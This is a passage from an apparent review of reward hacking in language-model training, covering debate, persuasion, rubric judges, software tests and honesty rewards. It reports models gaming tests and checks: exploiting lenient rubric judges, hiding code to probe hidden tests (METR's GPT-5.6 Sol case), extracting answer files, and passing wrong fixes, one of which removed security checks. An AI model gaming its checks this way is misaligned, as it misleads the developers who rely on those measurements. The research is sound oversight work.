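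Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a more elaborate form of help. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, each with an incentive to expose the other's mistakes, and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), running experiments in which 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar technologies. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. A single AI adviser arguing for an assigned answer produced no improvement. Debate followed by a weighted vote among several judges did best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

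These are real gains, but judges had only two answers to choose from, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers had also arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief, so debate had many errors to correct. The adviser was also a weak comparison, because it had to defend the wrong answer as often as the right one.

Results are uneven when weaker AI systems act as judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a stronger model answer programming and logic problems, a critic agree or disagree, and a weaker model give the verdict. In three of five pairings of models, the critic cut the share of wrong answers that the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed the share of right answers the judge rejected. That is an improvement by either test in the worked example. In the other two pairings,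 the critic made no difference. The critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the work much less often once it had a critic to summarise. A single critique worked nearly as well as a longer exchange.

None of these trials trained a policy on the assisted labels. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did so at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using mathematics problems with checkable answers. A weaker Gemini model acted as judge throughout. The policy earned reward when the judge accepted its solutions. It also acted as critic, and in that role it earned reward when the judge rejected them.

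| Training reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

What happened after accuracy peaked matters more than the two-point gain. With the judge alone, reward kept rising while accuracy fell, the pattern Gao and colleagues found. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its highest level for many more training steps, so a developer who couldn't measure true quality would have less need to know when to stop. An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but another round of debate made up for it.

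Together, the trials support the second premise even for some models stronger than their judges. But all the evidence for the training benefit comes from AI judges on problems with checkable answers, and nobody has shown that human raters with the same help would train a better policy.

### Whether an assistant can mislead the rater

The main objection to AI assistance is that it puts a persuasive system between the rater and the answer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how persuasive such a system can be. In four experiments with 6,923 people, AI systems and human persuaders tried to change participants' minds in text conversations, mostly about British policy questions. The AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared in advance. The AI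 systems remained more persuasive even after the debaters were coached against them. In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 increased charitable donations more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

The mechanism is worrying for anyone who relies on human ratings. Persuasion correlated closely with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and less closely with the number of accurate ones. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Much of the effect on opinions wore off within five to ten months, but that doesn't help when a rater's verdict enters the training data within minutes.

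Hackenburg and colleagues, however, studied persuasion rather than rating. Their AI systems were told to persuade, and most of the policy questions had no correct answer. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to rating. It had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits, at a cost of $4.50 per judgment plus a 50-cent bonus for being right. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as technical jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 points toward the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only tricks that swayed at least one AI judge, so more ordinary rhetoric might have a smaller effect.

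Developers can remove some of this advantage. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Kenton and colleagues also had to limit length. Without a word limit, their critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased toward length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but kept the critic from explaining complicated errors clearly.

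The more general reply to the objection is that finding a flaw is often easier than producing a sound answer, so even a weaker assistant or rater can catch a stronger model's mistakes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that producing an answer means searching a vast number of possibilities for one that works, whereas checking means examining just one. A false claim may also be harder to defend than to attack. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued more convincingly for positions that matched their measured beliefs, although its questions were subjective.

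*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested the idea on difficult mathematics and found that models judged the steps of their own solutions correctly more often than they produced correct steps. This is a low bar, because if 60% of the steps are right, a checker that approves every step will also be right 60% of the time.

The rule also fails on some tasks. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that producing an answer can be easier than checking one when many answers are correct. Anyone can draw two networks with different structures by giving them different numbers of links, but deciding whether two given networks have the same structure can be hard. Factual questions are another doubtful case, since a model that doesn't know the answer may not recognise it either. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an experiment in which one model was no better at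 checking factual answers than at producing them.

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the benefit of a critic depended on whether it was better than the judge at checking and whether the judge then verified what it had written. The gap between the critic's ability to solve problems and its ability to check them did not predict which pairings would benefit, so easier checking alone does not make a critic useful. A developer can measure the critic's advantage over the judge and the judge's verification before relying on the labels.

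A critic's omissions are harder to guard against. A rater can check a reported flaw, but a critique that omits a serious flaw looks the same as one written about a sound answer. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote better critiques, even of their own answers, although those answers were harder to fault. But they found no clear evidence that the critiques were catching up with the models' ability to tell good answers from bad, so a model may detect a flaw without describing it. Rewarding a critic whenever the judge rejects an answer encourages it to report such flaws, but also to invent flaws that the judge will believe.

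## Scoring answers against detailed rubrics

A rater is less likely to overlook a flaw if the scoring form has a line for it. A developer can therefore write a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria for a prompt, and have a person or an AI judge give a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion in place of one overall opinion. Criteria that describe something a good answer should contain have positive weights, and criteria that describe faults have negative ones. The reward is then

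reward = (weight of desired features present + weight of faults avoided) / total weight

where every weight counts as a positive number. It runs from 0 to 1.

Take the earlier question about a positive test for a rare disease. Answer A gave the correct 8% with two lines of bare arithmetic, and answer B gave 90% with a sympathetic explanation. A rubric for that question might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
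|---|---|---|---|
| States that the chance is about 8% | +5 | Yes | No |
| Explains that most positive results come from healthy people because the disease is rare | +3 | No | No |
| Suggests questions to ask a doctor | +2 | No | Yes |
| Uses language a layperson can follow | +2 | No | Yes |
| Contains a false statement | −3 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | 8/15 = 0.53 | 4/15 = 0.27 |

Seventy percent of raters preferred B, but A scores higher on the rubric because someone who knew the correct answer wrote it into the first criterion. The judge only has to look for that number instead of working out the probability. For each prompt, training then reinforces the policy's answers that score above their group's average.

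The judge can still get individual criteria wrong. Suppose B also mentions that the disease is rare, and the judge accepts this as the explanation that the second criterion requires. B's reward rises to 7/15. If the judge also misses the false statement, B gets 10/15 and beats A.

### Who writes the criteria and who applies them

Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations used to evaluate language models. Expert writing is expensive and hard to scale, as *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out, so developers often have a language model write the rubrics they train on. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) finds signs of this practice in the technical reports for four commercial systems, Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, although those reports document it only in part.

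The judge that applies the rubric during training is usually a language model too. One of the medical training runs described below made five passes through 12,519 prompts, with 16 answers to each prompt on every pass, or about a million answers in total.

The experiments in this section show how a policy exploits an AI judge that scores answers against a rubric. None of them used rewards from human raters. People may make some of the same mistakes, such as giving credit for a point the answer only implies, but they may also lose patience with long answers that an AI judge would reward. The results are therefore direct evidence about rubrics as developers now use them, but only indirect evidence about people.

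### What happens with a weak judge

The most detailed study comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using machine-written rubrics. They ran each training twice, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but their grades did not affect the reward.

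Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Criteria wrongly credited before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
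| Weak | Science | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of what the policy appeared to be learning was not real, according to the panel. This share could rise because real improvements had run out, even if the judge gave mistaken credit no more often than before, and that partly explains the increase. The panel's own score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by the middle of training and then slipped to 0.36, while the weak judge's score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues had found the same rise and fall with learned reward models.

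HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. With the weak judge, the model improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

Training also widened the difference between the judges. Before it began, the weak judge wrongly credited two to four times as many criteria as the strong one. During training, it gave about seven times as many incorrect credits. (The two counts define a mistake slightly differently, so the comparison is rough.)

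Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model explain each of 53,447 incorrect credits and sorted the explanations into three groups. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out, like the explanation in the worked example. In 29%, the judge matched too loosely, such as by accepting a related concept or the right general topic. These proportions were much the same early and late in training, in both subjects and with both judges. The judges made these mistakes even though they had instructions to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it.

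When Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against medical and science experts on other answers, its members scored between 79 and 81 on a 100-point measure of agreement. The strong judge scored about 80, and the weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Since the strong judge agreed with experts about as well as the panel did, some of the credits counted against the strong judge may have been the panel's mistakes. Each condition also had only one training run, so nobody knows how much the figures would vary between runs.

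A developer without such a panel may be able to tell when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric into the policy's instructions, had it write ten answers to each prompt, and measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to write answers that fit the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak judge's score gave no such signal and was still at or near its maximum when training ended.

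### When the rubric leaves something out

A stronger judge applies the rubric more accurately, but it cannot penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by comparing the medical model trained with the strong judge to the model it started from. The three panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it.

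Without the rubric, they also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long. Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics rewarded. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a particular fact, a list of at least three symptoms, or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9% was on criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. The first kind is much easier to write, because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should include but not every way it might mislead.

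The weights reward answers mainly for meeting the presence criteria. Over training, the share of these criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, which added about 13 points to the total score. The share of the other criteria that they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%, which lowered the score by less than a fifth of a point. Failing all of those other criteria would have lowered it by only about 4 points. Yes-or-no verdicts weaken the penalty further. In the worked example, an answer loses 3 points whether it contains one false statement or ten, so after the first mistake it can add doubtful claims without losing more points.

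The judges without the rubric, however, had instructions that favored short answers. They had to score conciseness separately and rank a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. The scale for factual correctness counted false claims, so an answer that was three times as long and equally careful would have lost marks. Length may explain most of the lost marks. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion of claims that were false did not rise (−0.01). The policy seems to have learned to say more without becoming less accurate per claim, though a patient who reads the longer answer still sees more false claims.

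The disagreement was smaller on HealthBench prompts. Judges without the rubric preferred the original model in 57% of the cases they could decide, and its overall rating was only 0.24 points higher. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effect to HealthBench's more balanced criteria, with 22.5% of the weight on those that penalise faults. That balance could help explain the verdicts of judges who used the criteria, but not the verdicts of judges who never saw them, since the training hadn't used the criteria either.

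Replacing the weak judge with the strong one cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even in the best of the four training runs, science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons against the original. The stopping signal described above measures how closely the policy follows the rubric, and with the strong judge it kept improving to the end of training, so it would not have warned the developer.

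### Repairing the rubric before training

A developer can look for missing criteria in advance. RubricArmor, the system that Yang, Zhang and colleagues built, has one language model write an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. In one of their examples, the rubric for a geography question only checks that the answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. A second model confirms that the flaw is real and serious. A third revises the rubric, and the system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves. The system tries up to seven times, but stops early if three attempts in a row leave the rubric unchanged.

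The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote in a single attempt scored the better answer higher 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. Longer lists don't explain the improvement, since the average rubric on one of the test suites grew only from 4.4 criteria to 4.7. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible flaws instead of writing out an actual bad answer.

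Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small policies on the repaired rubrics, and these did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubric-writing methods. They led in every comparison that corrected for length or style, which suggests they had not simply learned to write more. On the hardest HealthBench questions, the policy with 7 billion parameters averaged 32.2, against 29.6 for the same policy trained on unrepaired rubrics and 28.9 before training. The researchers call this "indirect" evidence about reward hacking. Nobody measured how much the final policies still exploited the judge. The repaired rubrics will also omit any flaw that neither the attacking model nor the confirming model recognises.

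### Changing the criteria during training

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave the rubric unchanged but ignore a random subset of its criteria at each training step. They score all the answers to a prompt at that step on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. The aim is that a trick for satisfying one criterion will no longer reliably raise the score.

Suppose one answer beats its group's average by 6 points on a single criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of six criteria. Both lead by 6 points under the full rubric. If each criterion has an even chance of being dropped, both leads average 3 points, but the first is always either 6 or 0, while the second falls between 2 and 4 about 78% of the time. Learning is slower when rewards are noisier, so training should make slower progress on tricks aimed at one criterion than on broad improvements.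 Yang, Guo and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. By the same reasoning, dropping criteria should do little against an answer that uses padding to score well on many criteria at once.

They trained models with up to 8 billion parameters, again with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and checked the answers on other benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much. These are its scores for the largest model:

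| | Highest score in training | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, about half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half the criteria dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without it. Stopping near step 200 with the full rubric would have produced a much better science model than continuing with dropout, so dropout is most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop training.

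Dropping 60% of the rubric's criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the policy's answers also did worse than leaving the rubric alone. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them independently. If three criteria express the same requirement, dropping each independently with 50% probability removes all three only one time in eight. The rest of the time, the policy can still earn credit for the same trick.

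### Detecting the problem as it starts

A detector is hard to test on ordinary training runs because nobody knows exactly when the exploitation began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by deliberately adding a flaw to the reward. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against the rubric and another adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature: certain words, a set format, a blessing, or self-praise. Because the two scores are separate, the researchers can see when the policy starts to pursue the bonus at the expense of the task.

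The policy, a model with 4 billion parameters, did so in six of eight settings, and its performance could drop sharply as a result. After training on HealthBench with the bonus for self-praise, it scored 36.1 on that benchmark, compared with 47.4 after training without the bonus and 42.8 before training.

The policy began exploiting each feature somewhere between step 68 and step 478, depending on how often the feature had accompanied good answers early in training. Blessings and favoured words appeared about as often in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and the policy began exploiting them by step 116. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it. The pattern is only suggestive because there are just six cases, but it is what one would expect if training reinforces habits that happen to be present when the reward is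 high.

Wang and colleagues also built a detector, an AI agent that reads the training logs, compares early answers with late ones, and runs its own statistics to find the step at which the exploitation began. It sees the total score but not the separate bonus. The best version found the problem in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that examined the policy's reasoning at fixed points missed three. The policy had exploited a planted fault in every run compared, so the results don't measure how often the detector would raise a false alarm. The detector also only reports the fault, so a person still has to fix the reward.

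### How this bears on the two views

Only the judge differed between the runs, so the results with strong and weak judges are among the best evidence for the second premise of the defect view, that better supervision shrinks the errors. Mahmoud and colleagues also repeated the medical run with the weak judge on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Again, the share of new credits that the panel rejected started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Larger policies did not exploit the judge more over that range, which gives the third premise some support.

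The results of these experiments can be explained without a policy that intends to mislead. The policy benefited from the same kinds of grading mistakes throughout training, with no sign of new tactics, and the timing in CHERRL fits simple reinforcement. This is consistent with the fifth premise, though few people would expect strategy from models this small. The regularity of the mistakes also counts against the first premise, at least for AI judges, because errors that recur in the same proportions across judges and subjects are not random.

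A defender of the precursor view can reply that all of this depended on having better judges than the one used in training. The policies were small, and the panel consisted of some of the most capable models available. A company training a frontier model has no panel of more capable models to use. The result with the incomplete rubric is more troubling, because the reward, the panel's rubric scores and the stopping signal all improved while judges without the rubric thought the answers were getting worse. A developer who relied on those three measures would have released the worse model.

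An experiment that Mahmoud and colleagues suggest but did not run could show whether that is a lasting problem or an ordinary oversight. A developer could keep the strong judge, give errors and padding more weight in the rubric, and check whether judges without the rubric then prefer the trained model.

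## Replacing ratings with automatic checks

When a program can check whether an answer is right, a developer can train a model without raters or AI judges. The program compares the model's final answer with a known solution in mathematics, or runs the model's code against a set of tests in programming. Researchers call the resulting score a verifiable reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checks, reports that most openly released reasoning models now train on such rewards.

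### How a check becomes a reward

The policy writes a group of answers to the same problem, often eight, and the check gives each answer a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely. If two answers in eight are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. (Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation.) If all eight are right or all are wrong, the policy learns nothing from that problem.

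In the medical example, the check would test whether the final answer is about 8%. An answer of 90% earns 0, with or without a sympathetic explanation, so the policy gains nothing by making a wrong answer either convincing or easy to spot. A right answer reached through bad reasoning still earns full reward.

### A weak test and a better one

Programs are harder to check than numbers, because a test can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give the example of a function that should return the *n*th term of an arithmetic progression with first term *a* and step *d*. Here are a correct program and a wrong one, with two possible tests:

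| Program | Weak test: 4th term when a = 5 and d = 0 | Better test: 5th term when a = 1 and d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a + (n − 1) × d (correct) | 5, pass | 9, pass |
| a + (n − 2) × d (wrong) | 5, pass | 7, fail |

The weak test uses a progression whose terms are all the same, so a program that miscounts the steps still returns the right number. Suppose a group of eight programs contains three that are correct, three that miscount and two that crash. Six pass the weak test, and GRPO gives the correct and miscounting programs the same advantage, 0.25. Under the better test, the correct programs get 0.625 and the miscounting ones get −0.375.

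The better test has gaps too. A program that ignores its input and always returns 9 would pass it. Running both tests would catch that program, but not one that contains a two-line table of the expected results.

Bottman and Oblomkov studied what happens when a reward pays for a claim that no test can confirm. They asked small models whether a given program was correct. A model could report a bug and supply an input on which the program failed, which a check can confirm, or it could say that the program was correct. The reward paid *b* for every verdict of "correct" and *r* for every confirmed bug report. If a fraction *p* of a model's bug reports hold up, then on a buggy program an honest attempt earns *pr* on average, while a false "correct" always earns *b*. Honesty therefore pays if

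p × r / b > 1

One of the coding models had a *p* of 0.735 before training, so the reward for a confirmed report had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct". Honesty did not collapse in any run above the threshold. It usually collapsed below the threshold, although a model could avoid this if its bug reports improved quickly enough. Rewarding bug reports too heavily caused the opposite fault, and with *pr/b* at 3, both coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

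### How often the checks are wrong

Rule-based checkers in mathematics mostly err by rejecting right answers, such as 0.5 when the answer key has 1/2. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, such a checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected answer earns 0, a right answer earns on average 0.90 more than a wrong one with the rule-based checker, but only 0.50 more with the language model.

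Gupta and Joshi conclude that if the errors are random, a smaller gap mostly slows learning. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger do much more harm. In one controlled experiment, researchers planted a flaw that made the checker accept wrong answers containing the word "python". Accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. This matches the earlier contrast between random rating errors and shared biases.

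The best-known figures for programming come from benchmarks. In SWE-bench Pro, models make changes to real software projects, and hidden tests grade the results. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit from July 2026, estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The estimate was 27.4% from an automated pipeline and 34.1% from experienced software engineers. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, which it had made only that February.

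Good programs fail many of the broken tasks in the 30% because the tests are too strict or the instructions omit a requirement. Only tests with low coverage let incomplete programs pass, which could teach a model that looking right is enough. The engineers chose low coverage as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the pipeline did so for 4.1%. Both figures may be too low, because the screening relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a wrong program that passes leaves no such record.

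An audit of a benchmark is also only indirect evidence about training. Developers use SWE-bench Pro to compare finished models, and the tests they use in training may be better or worse.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 5,016 records of an AI agent fixing bugs. Researchers had used these records to fine-tune a coding model, keeping only fixes that passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 fixes whose code differed from the reference fix, and 19.4% of them gave a different result from the reference on a case that the bug report described. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a change in list order, but a language model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. One handled only the exact input that the test used, and another removed security checks from a service that issues access tokens. The same method gave rates of 5.4% and 2.3%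 on two other training sets. No person checked the verdicts, and the 6.9% could be anywhere from 6.4% to 10.5%, depending on how two AI reviewers' verdicts are combined.

In one experiment, mistakes of this kind made little difference to the resulting model's performance on new tasks. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained the same small model twice on the same programming tasks, rewarding one version for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a set of about 105. Zhang had published the analysis plan in advance. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, but the two versions differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks. Close to half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs.

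The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Training seems to have rewarded existing errors without teaching the model to produce more of them. The defect view would predict this result, but the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and were trained for only 400 steps.

### How often models game the tests

A program can pass a weak test by accident, so counting wrong passes overstates deliberate or learned gaming. *Countdown-Code* (2026) therefore gives a model some visible tests, keeps others hidden, and has a monitor examine the solutions. Its measure is

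gaming rate = confirmed cheating solutions / all solutions that pass the visible tests

Solutions that fail the visible tests don't count, because otherwise a model too weak to pass anything would appear perfectly honest. *FrogNano* (2026) also separates attempts to cheat from successful cheating. A model that weakens a test file has attempted to cheat, but the attempt fails if the grading program restores the original file.

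How often models exploit automatic checks varies widely between models and tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of 13 frontier models using software tools, in which the models exploited the grading scripts in 0% to 22.3% of cases. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had five models play the word game Wordle with the solution hidden where they could find it. Two, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, never used it. The other three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, often needed several games to discover that they could look up the solution, but a model that had done so once almost always did so again.

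METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, ran into the problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

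| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It reported detecting cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, though prompts and task wording can also affect the rate. Discarding attempts with detected cheating doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

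METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was open, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It added that it might worry more if future models cheated much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR's concern about tests is the same as Cotra's objection to relying on a good record of repairs.

### What developers changed

Some repairs simply take the grading out of the model's reach. In *FrogNano*, the agent can edit any file while it works, but the grading program discards its changes to the hidden test files before running them. Other repairs add test cases or close known loopholes. These are some of the measured results, the first and third from Gupta and Joshi's survey and the second cited by Rajan:

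| Repair | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder-to-fool graders for tool-using agents | Exploits | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| Strengthened tests on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks | Successful attacks by Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 12.1% |
| AI judge retrained on inputs known to fool it | Average wrong approvals per training run | 655 | 42 |

The better graders did not reduce the models' success at the tasks. But the first two rows come from evaluations, so they show that the graders became harder to cheat, not that a model trained on them would cheat less. The retrained judge prevented training from collapsing, but a new search found inputs that still fooled such judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

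The largest published repair is *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026). Its maintainers had 23 engineers spend 404 hours on the benchmark. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. They also had engineers solve repaired tasks again without seeing the reference solution, and moved to a locked grading procedure that blocks exploits the old one allowed.

Rajan then asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to cheat on 100 of the repaired tasks, and it got a wrong program past the tests on 23 of them. One of these programs was supposed to rewrite database queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries that the tests used. Rajan did not run the same attack on the old version, so nobody knows how much the repair helped.

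An attack measures how often wrong programs can be made to pass the tests, which is more often than models' programs usually do so. On another benchmark, DeepSWE, the same kind of attack succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks, or 8%. When Rajan examined 1,344 passing programs that leading models submitted to DeepSWE in the ordinary way, AI reviewers confirmed only 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. Both counts are lower bounds.

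Automating the repairs is risky because the new tests need checking too. In Rajan's experiments, 61.9% of the usable repair tests that a language model wrote failed the correct program. Running each new test on both the correct program and the wrong one catches these faulty tests. With this check, Rajan produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the first training set.

### What happens to open-ended answers

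A model trained on automatic checks also writes explanations and descriptions that no program grades. Kirchner and colleagues had already found that rewarding correctness alone made mathematics solutions harder for people to check. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether something similar happens with image descriptions.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on questions about pictures, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy on questions about details that people tend to get wrong rose from 32.7% to 56.8%. They then had the original and trained models describe pictures freely, and asked ten people to judge 100 false sentences from each. The judges recognised 70% of the original model's false sentences as false, but only 60% of the trained model's.

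The drop in detection need not mean that the trained model's descriptions were more misleading overall. Suppose the original model makes 100 false statements, of which people catch 70 and miss 30. If training removes 25 of the 70 that people catch and changes nothing else, people will catch 45 of the remaining 75, or 60%, and still miss the same 30. However, on a separate captioning test, the share of captions mentioning an object that wasn't in the picture fell only from 29.6% to 28.8%, so training may not have removed many errors. The drop in detection is also uncertain. A cautious analysis that counts each sentence once gives an interval from a 3-point rise to a 23-point fall. The instructions also encouraged bold guesses, to produce more errors for the study.

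Pang and colleagues then made the penalty for a wrong answer depend on how many people miss the error. For example, 80% of people noticed that a cloudy sky was not "clear and cloudless", but only 20% noticed that a boat wasn't wooden. At the initial penalty strength, the penalty was 0.1 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. After this training, people recognised 77.2% of the false sentences, and accuracy on the difficult questions rose further, to 65.1%. People have to measure which errors are hard to see, so the reward again depends on human judgment, though in a limited way.

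Strict checks can also make answers less useful. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that training with a rule-based checker made false answers very rare but left few meaningful answers. A language model worked better as the checker, though such checkers can be fooled.

### Whether the fault disappears or moves to the test

Automatic checks remove the incentive to mislead when they cover everything the developer wants. Checking the final number in a mathematics problem comes close to this. Software tests cover only a sample of cases, so a program that merely looks right can still earn reward, but because of gaps in the tests rather than a rater's mistake.

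Automatic checks are still an improvement on ratings in most respects. A faulty test makes the same mistake every time, so an engineer can reproduce it, add a case that exposes it, and run that case to confirm the repair. A rater's mistake is harder to reproduce, and correcting it may require new instructions or a different rater. The repairs described above are good evidence that better supervision shrinks the errors, which is the second premise of the defect view.

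Automatic checks give weaker support to the third premise, that the errors don't outgrow the fixes. Rajan had two generations of Claude attack the tests for the same 49 tasks from an older benchmark, showing both models part of the reference solution. On 22.4% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found a program that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference. The newer Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. The tests had not changed, so a developer who audits them with one model can't assume that they will hold up against the next.

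## Training models to be honest and calibrated

An automatic check usually gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score, zero, so a model that is unsure loses nothing by guessing and will sometimes be right. Human ratings create a similar incentive, because raters often fail to notice that a confident answer is wrong. Developers can change the reward so that it favors admitting doubt, or leave the main reward alone and separately reward the model for reporting its own faults.

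### Why guessing pays

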